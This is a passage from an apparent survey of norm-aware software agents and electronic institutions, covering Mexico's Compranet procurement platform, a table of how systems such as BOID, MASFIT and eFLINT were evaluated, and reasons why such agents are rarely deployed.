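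Compranet lasted much longer. Noriega had warned that putting everything in one place concentrated the risk of technical and political failure, although it also made the system easier to introduce. Palco Quintanarroense, a regional news outlet, reported that the platform went down for two weeks in July 2022. According to another outlet, Plaza de Armas, the finance ministry explained that the platform ran on a type of server that was no longer sold. In January 2023 the government stopped publishing the contract databases, which journalists had used to expose corruption.

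Salazar Ortega (2025), in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en las contrataciones públicas*, argues that Chile's procurement system serves transparency better because it handles more of each transaction online and exchanges more data with other systems. Garrigues' *Mexico* summarises a reform, published in April 2025, that provided for replacing Mexico's platform, CompraNet. In Proyectos México's *CompraNet has been transformed into Compras MX*, the government now presents the new platform, ComprasMX, as a transformation of the old one.

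Researchers also tried using the approach to check a university's research records. *Autonomic Information Auditing through Electronic Institutions* (Ceballos, Noriega and Cantú, 2009) describes an electronic institution meant to gradually automate the work of human experts.

### How the systems were evaluated

The table compares these institutions with a sample of the systems from earlier sections and lists the most realistic evaluation that the designers reported for each.

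| System | Type of evaluation | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| BOID | Worked scenario | Small examples on a prototype |
| ν-BDI | Worked scenario | A hypothetical evacuation, with no running times |
| N-Jason | Worked scenario | A robot serving beer in a pub |
| Norms as trees of plans | Worked scenario | A commuter in six situations |
| N-2APL with 2OPL | Worked scenario | A location game played by software agents |
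| n-BDI | Simulation | 1,000 runs per setting, on grids of up to 10 × 10 cells |
| Human-inspired model | Simulation | 1,000 runs of a driving assistant |
| Normative supervisor | Simulation | 100 games of Pac-Man per setting |
| π-NoCCHIO | Simulation | A taxi on a 10 × 10 grid |
| mWater | Simulation | A market for water rights |
| MASFIT | User study | Adoption tests with fish buyers |
| eFLINT | Field use | One working service among 11 systems, most of them experimental |
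| Hotel system | Field use | 80 hotels |
| Compranet | Field use | Mexico's federal procurement |

The first nine rows are designs for agents that take norms into account, and none of them got beyond a scenario or a simulation. The deployed systems record duties, organise procedures or apply fixed rules, and none depends on an agent that can knowingly break a norm. Companies rarely publish descriptions of their internal software, so some may use such agents without researchers knowing.

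Timotheus Kampik, who works at the software company SAP and at Umeå University, described a similar division at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar. In the report by De Vos and colleagues, he notes that companies already use business rule engines, programs that apply a stored set of rules to each case, to enforce norms and check compliance. People still handle the exceptions, decide when a violation is justified and change the norms. Kampik says this takes organisations considerable effort, and he wants software agents to do more of it. This is one expert's judgement, but it fits the pattern in the table.

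### Why so few norm-aware agents are in use

The effort of encoding norms is a common explanation, and the hotel system gives a rough idea of how much is involved. Robles Pompa counted 615 scripts for coordinating agents, almost 3,000 business rules and 10 engineers. However, these figures cover a whole hotel system, including its reports and database queries, and a conventional product would have needed much of the same work.

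Companies that use rule engines already pay to encode norms, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. Developers have also adopted the Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard for stating how people may use data and other digital goods, even though it still lacks a complete formal semantics. Without a complete semantics, two programs may interpret the same policy differently, and nobody can prove that either is right. Cost better explains why people still handle exceptions, since nobody can list them all in advance.

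Another obstacle, according to Winikoff and colleagues, is that developers are unlikely to adopt a method that requires a modified agent platform. Six of the seven earlier approaches they compare require one, but they give no adoption figures to show that this has deterred anyone. The hotel company built its own middleware when it saw a commercial reason to. Winikoff and colleagues published their own method only in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether removing the obstacle increases adoption.

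Legal and commercial arrangements can also hold a system back. Noriega reports first-hand that MASFIT needed contracts between the technology company and the auction houses, and between the auction houses and the buyers. Buyers had to provide credit guarantees, and the technology company had to accept penalties if the system failed. The software worked before the business model was settled. Remote bidding did have customers, since the trade magazine World Fishing reported that a rival company, Pefa, connected fish auctions and remote buyers over the internet.

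Organisations may also see little need for software that can decide to break a rule. In MASFIT the operator could block every invalid bid, and in Compranet officials had the authority to settle disputes and were accountable for their decisions. An employer may likewise prefer to leave justified violations to a person who has the authority to decide and can be held accountable, although nobody has tested this explanation directly. No system in the table was compared with the obvious alternative, a rule engine that refers difficult cases to an employee. A company would need that comparison, including the cost of wrongly granted exceptions, to decide whether a norm-aware agent was worth buying.
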